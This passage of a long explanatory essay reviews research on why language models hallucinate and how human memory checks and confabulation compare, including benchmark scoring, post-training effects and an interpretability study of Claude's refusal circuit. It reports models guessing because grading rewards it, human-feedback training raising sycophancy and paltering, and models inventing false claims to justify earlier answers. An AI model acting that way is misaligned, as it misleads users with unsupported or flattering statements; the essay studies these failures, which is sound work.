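where N is the number of training statements and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. With a billion statements about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the second and third terms each take off about half a percentage point. A calibrated model therefore makes errors in at least 19% of its output, and the memorising learner makes them in just under 20%, so there is hardly any room between the limits. With only a million statements, the third term takes off nearly 12 points, and the guaranteed minimum falls to less than 8%.

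A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but a calibrated base model gives that answer only as often as its training text does for that kind of question. People who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom publish a sentence saying so, so the text presumably contains many dates and few admissions of ignorance. The simplest reason why a base model gives answers without grounds may be that it imitates writers who mostly had grounds for theirs.

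Few real facts are as arbitrary as the theorem assumes, since a name may suggest a nationality or a job title may suggest an age. Still, language models do get birthdays wrong in practice. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since he was born in the autumn.

### Why guessing pays

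Post-training is the obvious stage at which to teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores less than "I don't know", and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. For example, guessing a person's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

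Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of grading. The tenth, WildBench, has a model mark replies on a scale from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing hallucinations.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

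| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Deducting even 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

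The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1−t)

which is above zero exactly when c is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
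|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Under ordinary grading, a model that is 60% sure should answer, since it expects 0.6 points. At t = 0.75 it expects 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. (The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

Some exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues also want the confidence threshold for answering stated in each question, so that a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting when it abstains. They want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a few separate hallucination tests will have little effect while the well-known leaderboards reward guessing.

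The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether leaderboards explain how developers train their models is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues support their answer with a survey of benchmarks rather than an experiment. OpenAI accepts in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The post's table also shows that a company can accept a slightly lower accuracy score and train a model to leave half the questions unanswered. A better test would be to train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one loses points for wrong answers.

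### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Even with ideal incentives, it might be impossible to build a model that never hallucinates. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) offers a proof that it is impossible. The paper defines a world as a function that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates in that world if, however long it is trained, it still gives a different output for at least one input.

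Their proof is a diagonal argument, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all the models and all the questions, then choose a correct answer to each question that differs from the answer given by the model with the same number. Here is an example with three models and three questions.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
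|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **red** | red | blue |
| Model 2 | blue | **blue** | blue |
| Model 3 | blue | red | **red** |
| Correct answer | blue | red | blue |

Every model on the list is wrong at least once, and the same method works for an infinite list. Xu and colleagues also give a version where the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 1 through n. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

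Xu and colleagues prove that every model on their list fails in some possible world, by choosing the correct answers so as to defeat those models. The proof is valid, but it doesn't establish how often a model fails in our world. Even infinitely many errors may matter little. A model that was wrong about every question longer than a million words would make infinitely many errors, but hardly anyone would see one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a formal argument along these lines. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) describes that argument as a proof that good enough data and algorithms can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes.

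The more important objection is that each question in Xu and colleagues' world has only one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the correct output is something else. Kalai and colleagues reply that a non-hallucinating system is easy to build. It could use a database to answer questions such as what the chemical symbol for gold is, use a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and say "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, because pretraining makes them calibrated.

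If hallucination means asserting something without grounds, a model can avoid it by abstaining, because a speaker who abstains asserts nothing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) uses the halting problem to argue that hallucination is inevitable. The problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever finish running, and no program can solve it for all cases. A model that had to answer yes or no would therefore be wrong infinitely often, since correcting a finite list of mistakes would yield a complete solution. The paper adds that a model which refuses to answer reveals its incompleteness, which is true, but an incomplete model can still be free of hallucinations.

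Cossio concludes from Xu and colleagues' theorem that models can't eliminate hallucination on their own and so need outside help, such as document search or human review. Outside help may be a good idea, but the theorem isn't a reason to prefer a search tool. A model combined with a fixed, computable tool is still a computable system, so the same diagonal argument applies to it. Mohsin and colleagues make this point about using a second language model to correct the first.

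### What abstaining costs

A system that answers nothing never hallucinates, so the useful question is how much a system can answer without error. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) shows that computability theory also limits this. In a formal theory rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be proved, some can be refuted, and some can be neither proved nor refuted. No program that always replies can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may say "I don't know" to the rest.

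A program could search for a proof and a disproof of a statement at the same time and reply when it found one. It would never be wrong, but if the statement had neither, the search would never end. If the program stopped after a fixed time, it would also leave some provable statements unanswered because their proofs were too long. Imamura doesn't claim a new theorem. The limit disappears in simpler subjects, such as arithmetic with addition only, and the result doesn't predict how often a real chatbot errs.

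In 2024, Bastounis and colleagues proved a related result about consistent systems, which get a question's paraphrases right whenever they get the question right. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), they showed that a consistent system that always answers will hallucinate infinitely often on some classes of problems, including at least one in basic arithmetic. To avoid this, the system has to work out when to give up. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because current models may not be consistent in this sense.

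Another impossibility result, by Karpowicz, concerns models that combine pieces of knowledge. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes it as a proof that such models can't meet four goals at once: representing knowledge truthfully, conserving information, revealing everything relevant, and making the best use of what the model knows. Guaranteeing truthfulness would therefore mean giving up at least one of the other three. Like Imamura's result, this shifts the dispute from whether errors can be avoided to what must be given up to avoid them.

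On factual questions, how many right answers a model must withhold to avoid giving wrong ones depends on how well it can tell the two apart. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) calls this ability discrimination. Calibration isn't enough for it, since someone who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads is calibrated but can't predict any of the tosses. Researchers measure discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

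Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong and had a discrimination score of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its right answers. With a score of 0.85, it would still have had to withhold about 28%, and the share fell below 5% only at scores of 0.95 or more. They report that published methods mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

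These figures come from a simulation, and a model with a better measure of confidence would lose fewer right answers. But they help explain why developers might let a model answer even without leaderboards, since users would notice losing half of the right answers. OpenAI's post adds that a little knowledge can make abstention harder. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can respond to a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

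A model that is uncertain can express doubt about its answer instead of abstaining or asserting a guess. Yona and colleagues recommend this so that users still get the answer but know not to rely on it.

### What post-training adds

Post-training removes some errors. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which it led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But some of the methods also create new incentives for models to sound sure.

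In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, and developers train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. A rater who doesn't check the facts can judge only how an answer reads. Imamura cites experiments by Nirman and colleagues (2024) in which many users preferred confident falsehoods, or falsehoods without any warning, to an open admission of ignorance. He also cites work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in which raters sometimes preferred agreeable or well-written answers to truthful ones. If raters behave like this, training on their preferences will make a model sound more confident without giving it any more grounds for what it says.

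OpenAI found that the probabilities the pretrained GPT-4 model assigned to its answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right. After reinforcement learning, the match was worse.

In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues used Frankfurt's idea of indifference to the truth to study the effect of human feedback on language models. They compared a model's claims with its apparent beliefs, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. Their "bullshit index" is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the two. It is near 0 if the claims closely follow the beliefs or reliably contradict them, as a consistent liar's would, and near 1 if the two are nearly unrelated.

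In the study, training on human feedback raised the index. In simulated shopping conversations, it also made models more likely to claim that a product had a desirable feature when they had no information about it, which is an unsupported statement. Asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. Paltering differs from making unsupported statements, because the statements used may have good grounds. The index also treats the model's probabilities as its beliefs, which they may not be.

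Developers can also cause hallucinations by introducing new facts during post-training, when they often train a model on questions paired with correct answers. If an answer isn't already in the model's weights, the example may train the model to state things it has no grounds for, even though the answer is true.

Gekhman and colleagues tested in 2024 how training a model on facts it doesn't know affects its answers about facts it does. They checked which facts the model knew by asking about each one repeatedly, then trained it on question sets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, it made more errors about facts it had known before. Stopping the training early prevented many of these errors, since the model hadn't yet learned most of the new facts.

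Later work supports the concern. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies and found that training on new people quickly damaged what a model remembered about the old ones. Yona and colleagues list two kinds of remedy: filtering the training data, and regularisation, which limits how a model adapts to its training examples. Developers can also train models to abstain, and models have internal circuits that affect whether they try to answer. Both depend on the model having some signal of what it doesn't know.

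Training to reason at length helped DeepSeek-R1 count letters, but Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning increased hallucination or made models worse at abstaining. They think this happens because the training rewards a model more for completing a line of reasoning than for giving up.

### How one error leads to another

An error early in an answer can lead to others, because a model generates each word based on the text so far, including its own. Suppose a user asks whether 9,677 is prime, which it is, and the model's first word is "No". The most likely continuation is then an explanation of why it isn't prime, so the model might add a second false statement, such as that 9,677 is 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685.

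A language model that gives a wrong answer can go on to make other false claims to justify it. Zhang, Press and colleagues called this snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections between cities. The models usually answered at once and then justified the answer, often with false claims. When the researchers showed them those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 87%.

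So the models often made a claim because it fit what they had already written, even though they had the information needed to reject it. This looks like the error of the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down, although those people were misled by an experimenter rather than by their own first word. Singletons can't explain this kind of error, because the models weren't missing facts, and it adds to the minimum error rate that Kalai and colleagues derive.

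Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them. Today's reasoning models do this routinely, so they can try to find a number's factors before saying whether it is prime. But the longer text also gives them more chances to make an early mistake and build on it. A model can also build on mistakes from earlier in a conversation, since it reads its previous replies. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark, tests for hallucinations over several turns.

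## The checks inside a person

A language model that has started an answer with the wrong word tends to continue from it. People do this too, but they can also think of an answer and decide not to give it. Psychologists divide this ability into monitoring, or judging whether a candidate memory or sentence is right, and control, or deciding whether to say it. Either can fail without the other. A witness with poor monitoring may be unable to tell her accurate memories from her false ones, but if her control is what fails, she knows she is guessing and answers anyway.

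### Answering or keeping quiet

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) proposed a model of how monitoring and control work together when people answer from memory, for example when a barrister asks a witness what colour the getaway car was.

1. She searches her memory and finds a best candidate, "green".
2. She assesses the probability that this is right, say 70%.
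3. She sets a report criterion, which is the lowest probability at which she is willing to answer. It depends on what a right answer would gain her and what a wrong one would cost.
4. If the assessed probability reaches the criterion, she says "green". Otherwise she says that she doesn't remember.

A person might answer a friend's question if she is at least 50% sure, but need to be 90% sure to answer in court. If her confidence is between the two, she would answer her friend but not the court, although her memory is the same in both places.

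Koriat and Goldsmith score such reports in two ways. Accuracy is the share of the person's answers that are right, and quantity is the share of all the questions that they answer correctly. A witness who correctly names three of the five people in a room has an accuracy of 100% and a quantity of 60%. If she adds a fourth person who wasn't there, her accuracy falls to 75% but her quantity stays the same. When people have to answer every question, the two scores are always equal.

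Raising the criterion usually improves accuracy and reduces quantity. In one simulation, Koriat and Goldsmith assumed a perfectly calibrated person whose confidence is spread evenly over 11 levels, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. With ten questions at each level, the results are as follows.

| Report criterion | Answers given | Right answers | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (has to answer everything) | 110 | 55 | 50% | 50% |
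| 20% | 90 | 54 | 60% | 49% |
| 50% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 41% |
| 80% | 30 | 27 | 90% | 25% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 100% | 9% |

A little caution, going from 0% to 20%, removes 19 wrong answers and only one right one. Removing the last three wrong answers means going from 80% to 100%, which also removes 17 right ones.

As with language models, the number of right answers lost by raising the criterion depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If this person were certain of all 55 right answers and gave the other 55 no chance, any criterion above zero would bring accuracy to 100% without losing any right answers. If confidence had nothing to do with being right, raising the criterion would mean fewer right answers and leave accuracy at 50%.

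### Paying people to be careful

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students produced their own answers, and others chose from five options. They all first answered every question, guessing where necessary, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again but could skip questions. Under a moderate incentive, they gained one shekel for a right answer and lost one for a wrong one, on a random sample of 15 questions. Under a high incentive, every answer counted and a wrong one cost ten shekels.

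| Test | Right when forced to answer | Moderate incentive: accuracy (quantity) | High incentive: accuracy (quantity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the answer | 46.7% | 76.4% (38.0%) | 88.1% (38.5%) |
| Choosing from five | 63.5% | 84.4% (47.3%) | 91.1% (43.6%) |

The option to skip made the students' answers much more accurate. They changed only 1.1% of their answers between the two tests, so they improved by holding answers back rather than by remembering more. The high incentive reduced quantity, but the first row doesn't show this because the students in that condition had done better from the start. After adjusting for this difference and combining both kinds of test, Koriat and Goldsmith found that quantity fell from 44.6% to 39.1%.

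The students' thresholds for answering were also sensible. With equal gains and losses, the best policy is to answer when at least 50% sure, and with the tenfold penalty the threshold rises to about 91%. The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose for language models uses the same arithmetic. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that the students' average thresholds were 61% with equal gains and losses and 84% with the tenfold penalty. A single threshold for each student accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. Some of that fit is automatic, because the researchers picked each student's threshold to match that student's decisions.

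Even with ten shekels at stake, about one in eight of the answers that students produced themselves was wrong. The students relied almost completely on their confidence to decide whether to answer. Confidence had a correlation of 0.97 with answering but only 0.87 with being right, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment shows that skipping questions improves accuracy much less when confidence is a bad guide. They gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary questions and "deceptive" ones, such as the capital of Australia (many people confidently say Sydney) and the composer of the "Unfinished" Symphony (it was Schubert). When the students could skip questions, their accuracy on the ordinary ones rose from 27.9% to 75.0%. On the deceptive ones it rose only from 11.8% to 21.0%, although they needed 50% to break even.

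The deceptive questions were also harder, which might explain the difference. So Koriat and Goldsmith tested ordinary but very difficult questions, on which students forced to answer got 11.2% right, about the same as on the deceptive set. The option to skip raised accuracy on these questions to 63.0%. The students also used similar criteria for ordinary and deceptive questions, so their control was working, but their monitoring had failed and they had no way of noticing.

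These were trivia questions with one-word answers, and the researchers picked the deceptive ones because they mislead people. The percentages therefore don't measure how often witnesses are wrong. But the experiments show that people hold back much of what they have no grounds for when they have a reason to, provided they doubt it.

### Giving a vaguer answer

Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to the choice of how precise an answer to give, which they call control over "grain size". *Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Eyewitness Memory Reports in Autism* gives the example of a question about the colour of a man's hat. A typical person first tries a detailed answer, such as "navy blue", and says "dark" instead if her confidence in it is too low.

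A very vague answer, such as "some time in the last thousand years", is safe but useless. *Computer Mediated Social Comparative Feedback Does Not Affect Metacognitive Regulation of Memory* describes a revised version of the model that has separate criteria for accuracy and informativeness to address this. Somebody who knows very little can't meet both. Rakefet Ackerman and Goldsmith found in 2008 that people in this position often gave fairly precise answers despite having little confidence in them. If they don't mention their doubt, the listener may not realize they are guessing.

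### Where the confidence comes from

People can't directly check whether a memory is true, so they judge it by indirect signs, such as how easily it comes to mind. In 1993 Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay had people read possible answers before a general-knowledge test, including wrong ones such as "Hickok" for Buffalo Bill's surname, which was Cody. The answers people had read came to mind faster, and people trusted them more whether they were right or wrong. Ease is usually a reasonable sign because people tend to recall well-learned facts quickly, but wrong answers can also come to mind quickly, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia.

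People can also judge whether they know something before they recall it. Joseph Hart studied this "feeling of knowing" in 1965. He asked students general-knowledge questions and, when they couldn't recall an answer, had them say whether they would recognise it. On a later multiple-choice test, they picked the right answer more often when they had said they would recognise it. The feeling helps people decide whether to keep searching their memory. *Controlled Processes in Voluntary Remembering* (Koriat, Goldsmith and Halamish, 2008) places this decision among the controls that operate before retrieval.

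The feeling of knowing can be wrong because it depends partly on how familiar the question is. Koriat and Goldsmith cite experiments in which showing people part of a question in advance made them feel more likely to know the answer without improving their memory. It is also unclear whether some people are reliably better at these judgments than others. *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session* cites a study in which people who rated their knowledge highly in one session tended to do so again a week later, but people whose ratings were more accurate in the first session did not tend to be more accurate in the second.

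A missing memory can also be informative. Someone who wonders whether he once met the King can reason that he would surely remember it, and conclude that he didn't. Schacter, Israel and Racine called a version of this the distinctiveness heuristic in 1999. They used lists of related words, as in the experiments where people falsely remember "sleep", but showed some participants a picture with each word. Those participants were less likely to mistake other related words for ones on the lists, presumably because they expected to remember a picture and couldn't. The pictures helped both older and younger adults.

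### Working out where a memory came from

A person can be confident that something is familiar without knowing whether they saw it, heard about it or imagined it. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for distinguishing memories of one's own thoughts from memories of things one perceived. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) developed this into a general framework for identifying any source of a memory, including which of two people said something.

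The framework's main claim is that memories don't come with labels that give their source. People infer the source from what a memory is like:

- Memories of real events usually contain more sights, sounds and other perceptual detail, and more about the time and place.
- Memories of imagined events usually contain more traces of mental work, such as the effort of forming a picture.
- Meaning, emotion and general knowledge also count. A person can reject a vivid memory of a flying pig because pigs don't fly.

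According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, people usually weigh these features quickly and without much thought. They are more likely to reason carefully when a mistake would matter more. For example, a man may clearly remember Frank talking to Paul at a party, then recall that Frank was out of town that week and conclude that the memory must be wrong.

The weighing goes wrong when a memory has features typical of a different source. As *Neural Processes Underlying Memory Attribution on a Reality monitoring Task* explains, people are more likely to mistake an imagined object for a real one if they imagined it vividly or if the image came to them automatically. A vivid image leaves perceptual detail, and an automatic one leaves little trace of effort. The students who "remembered" hearing "sleep" may have thought of it automatically.

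Details from real memories can end up in imagined ones. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people were more likely to say they had seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen, as a lollipop resembles a magnifying glass. The error became more common as the number of similar objects increased. So someone who has seen many white vans might easily add a convincing number plate to one they only imagined.

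General knowledge can mislead people too. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how a reader may decide he must have read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. This works only as long as newspapers print what he expects of them.

In *Monitoring what is real*, Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) tested how well healthy people distinguish what they supplied themselves from what they were given. They showed 45 young adults familiar word pairs. Some pairs were complete, such as "Laurel and Hardy", while others lacked the second word, as in "Laurel and", and participants had to supply it. Participants said each pair aloud or silently to themselves, and later had to say whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it or never encountered the pair.

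People identified the source more accurately after speaking aloud than after speaking silently, and more accurately with written words than with spoken ones. Garrison and colleagues had expected spoken words to cause more errors because inner speech is more like a voice than like print. When people got the source wrong, they tended to say the word had come from outside. A witness with the same bias would be more likely to mistake a thought for something he had seen or heard than the reverse.

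One possible reason people attribute their own ideas to somebody else is that they wrongly assume they would remember thinking them up. Johnson and Raye called this the "it had to be you" effect.

### Catching slips of the tongue

Speakers also check the words they choose. In 1983 the psycholinguist Willem Levelt studied 959 corrections that Dutch speakers made while describing patterns of coloured dots. He proposed that people monitor their speech with the same system they use to understand other people. They listen to their own voice and also check phrases in inner speech before saying them. A slip caught at that stage never reaches the listener, though it may cause a hesitation.

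A 1982 experiment by Michael Motley and colleagues supports the idea that people check their words before speaking. The task led people to swap the first sounds of two words, and they did so less often when the result would have been obscene. But this check misses many errors. Levelt's speakers corrected fewer than half of the wrong colour names they produced.

It is less certain whether people use comprehension to check their speech. In 2011, Nozari, Dell and Schwartz studied people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, and found that how well they detected their own errors depended on their ability to produce speech rather than to understand it. Another theory is that the brain predicts how a person's own speech will sound and compares the prediction with what the person hears, but Garrison and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of such a mechanism for hearing.

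In all of these theories, the speech check compares words with what the speaker meant to say. A man who says "Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday" has corrected his sentence to match his belief about when a meeting took place, but the check would not catch the error if there had been no meeting.

### What confabulating patients show

If the internal check is separate from the memory it evaluates, brain damage should sometimes destroy one and spare the other. Patients who confabulate are therefore an important test of whether the two are separate.

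Michael Kopelman, a British neuropsychiatrist, distinguished two forms of confabulation in 1987. Provoked confabulations are errors that patients make when somebody tests their memory, and spontaneous ones occur without prompting. He found that patients with Alzheimer's disease or Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows years of heavy drinking, made errors when recalling a short story, and that healthy people made similar errors when tested after a week. Provoked confabulation may therefore be a normal response to a weak memory, so it isn't good evidence that a check has broken. Kopelman thought that spontaneous confabulation required something more than memory loss, probably damage to the frontal lobes.

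*Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes patients who act on their confabulations. A retired psychiatrist, in hospital after a brain aneurysm burst, kept walking out of therapy sessions because she was convinced she worked there and had patients to see. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she believed she was due in court. The psychiatrist's behaviour is hard to explain by the old idea, one of several listed in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, that patients invent things to avoid the embarrassment of a gap in memory.

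Both women were drawing on real memories of their working lives. Schnider argues that they couldn't sense that those memories didn't apply to the present. Among such patients without dementia or acute confusion, all those with a clearly limited injury had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the base of the frontal lobes, or to areas directly connected with it.

His test for this ability shows participants a long series of pictures and asks them to point out the repeats. In the first run this is easy, since any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. In the second run the researchers show the same pictures again, so every picture looks familiar, but they ask only about repeats within that run. When a lamp appears for the first time in the second run, the participant has to say "no", even though she saw it a few minutes ago in the first.

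Healthy people find this easy, and patients with amnesia who don't confabulate do no worse in the second run than in the first. Patients who confuse reality falsely claim to have already seen a picture in the current run much more often in the second run than in the first. This increase is larger in patients who are more disoriented about the date and where they are. When patients recover the ability to do the task, they also stop confabulating and become oriented again.

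Schnider thinks the brain makes this judgment before the person is aware of it. In recordings of healthy people's brain activity, a picture's first appearance within the second run produced a different response from all the others after only 200 to 300 milliseconds. In the first run, responses to new and repeated pictures differed at 400 to 600 milliseconds. He concludes that the brain decides whether a memory concerns the present before it recognises exactly what the memory is.

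He also suggests that the filter might work like extinction, the process by which animals learn that a signal no longer brings food. Monkeys with damage to the same part of the orbitofrontal cortex have trouble with this. The psychiatrist behaved similarly when she kept looking for patients she expected but never found. In a task where patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose, those who confused reality learned the rule as well as other amnesic patients but were slower to give it up when it stopped working.

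Patients' recovery is better evidence for Schnider's theory than the timing of the brain's response. The recordings show that healthy brains respond differently to the two kinds of picture very early, but they don't show that this early response keeps people from confabulating.

Some amnesic patients don't confabulate, which shows that memory can fail badly while the check still works. It is harder to show that the check can fail while memory still works, because Schnider's confabulating patients are also amnesic. But he reports that the hippocampus, which the brain needs to store new memories, is often undamaged in them. The extent of hippocampal damage affects how much they can store but not whether they confuse reality.

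### Faulty filter or faulty search

In Morris Moscovitch and Asaf Gilboa's alternative explanation of confabulation, a cue brings some memories to mind automatically, while others need a deliberate search. The frontal lobes direct the search and judge whether its results make sense. Patients confabulate when they search badly and accept what they find without checking it properly, so the fault isn't limited to deciding what belongs to the present.

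Gilboa, Moscovitch and colleagues supported this account in 2006 with tests that don't depend on the present. Patients who confabulated added invented details or material from elsewhere to fairy tales and Bible stories they had known since childhood. They also had trouble rejecting pictures that closely resembled ones they had seen, even within a single run. The failure of a filter that only separates present reality from the past would not obviously explain wrong details in a story like "Little Red Riding Hood".

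Schnider replies that spotting a lookalike and sensing what belongs to the present are different processes. In healthy people, the lookalike task also produces a distinct brain response at 200 to 300 milliseconds, but its electrical polarity is reversed. The processes may well differ, but that doesn't show which one has to fail before a patient confabulates.

Giving both tests to the same patients would be more informative. A patient who acts on false memories but does normally in the second run of Schnider's task would count against his theory. A patient who fails that task but spots lookalikes and retells fairy tales correctly would show that the filter can fail on its own. If she also confabulated, strategic search couldn't be the whole explanation. Researchers could also follow patients as they recovered and see which score returned to normal when the confabulations stopped.

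Researchers could also test these explanations by varying how much searching a question requires. If bad searches cause confabulation, good cues and more time should reduce it, but they should make little difference if the fault lies in a filter that finishes within a third of a second. The two groups' explanations may also apply to partly different patients, since Schnider concentrates on people who act on their confabulations and many patients only voice theirs.

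### Where healthy checks fail

People without brain damage have the same checks, but these work less well in some conditions, such as when attention is divided. Johnson and Mitchell explain that a distracted person may fail to store the details that would later identify a source, and that distraction during the judgment itself also increases errors. People don't seem to compensate by requiring more confidence before they answer. *The effects of distraction on metacognition and metacognition on distraction* found no significant change in this threshold, called the report criterion, when people were distracted.

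Time pressure has a similar effect because it limits the slower reasoning that caught the error about Frank. People can also recognise that something is familiar before they can tell whether they saw or imagined it. A witness who has to answer at once may therefore know that a face is familiar but not have time to work out that she saw it in a newspaper.

Older adults have more trouble than younger adults remembering where information came from, especially when the sources are alike. Schacter, Kaszniak and colleagues (1994) discuss evidence that ageing may damage memory for sources more than memory for facts. If so, an older person may correctly remember a claim about a medicine but forget that it came from an advertisement. Young children also have trouble remembering sources. Johnson and Mitchell suggest that the frontal lobes may be involved at both ages, since these mature late and are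 more likely to be damaged in old age.

Suggestion can get past the checks by supplying the detail people look for. Nautilus' *What Makes a Memory Real* describes an experiment in which 52% of participants came to believe that a made-up incident from their childhood had really happened. A person can believe this without remembering it, since he may reasonably trust someone who seems to know about his childhood. But if he then imagines the scene, he gives it the sights and sounds that normally mark a real memory.

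Motive affects what people remember as well as what they choose to report. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, people who chose to give less than their own standards required later remembered giving more than they had. People who kept to their standards did not show this bias, nor did people whom the researchers forced to make the same selfish choices. This suggests that people misremembered to protect their self-image, not because selfish choices are harder to remember.

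An incentive to be accurate can make people more careful about what they say, but it doesn't necessarily improve their judgment. *Reducing cheap talk* describes an experiment in which Koriat and colleagues paid people for accurately predicting what they would remember. People remembered much less after a week than after ten minutes, but their predictions didn't account for the difference.

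## The checks inside a language model

Language models, like people, have processes that can hold answers back. The one researchers understand best makes a model decline every question unless something in it looks familiar. Models also have signals that predict wrong answers but don't prevent them.

### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, may guess or decline depending on how it is prompted. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without marking it as part of a conversation, and it continued with pickleball. Such sentences usually end with a sport, and the model had nothing else to base an answer on. When they asked it in its role as an assistant which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a definitive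 record of him, so something about the conversation must have blocked the guess.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a replacement for part of Claude, built from 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph showing which features strengthened or weakened others. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested it by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

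For the question about Batkin, the graph shows roughly these steps:

1. Features that respond to any conversation between a user and an assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. This seems to happen whatever the user asks.
2. The name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. These also seem to be on by default for any name.
3. The word "sport" activates features that push the model to name a sport.
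4. The "can't answer" features win, and the reply begins with an apology.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, features that represent him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the model can answer "Basketball". In this circuit, the model declines by default and answers only when there is a sign of knowledge.

Lindsey and colleagues made the check fail in both directions. When they turned up the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", although it had the answer.

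Other interventions didn't work as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features much more strongly than the original prompts did to get interesting effects. They conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases are successes chosen from those. Even in these cases, the graphs leave out most of what the model does. The Batkin and Jordan experiments are good evidence that this check exists in one model, but they don't show how often the model relies on it or whether other models have it.

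### A familiar name and the wrong paper

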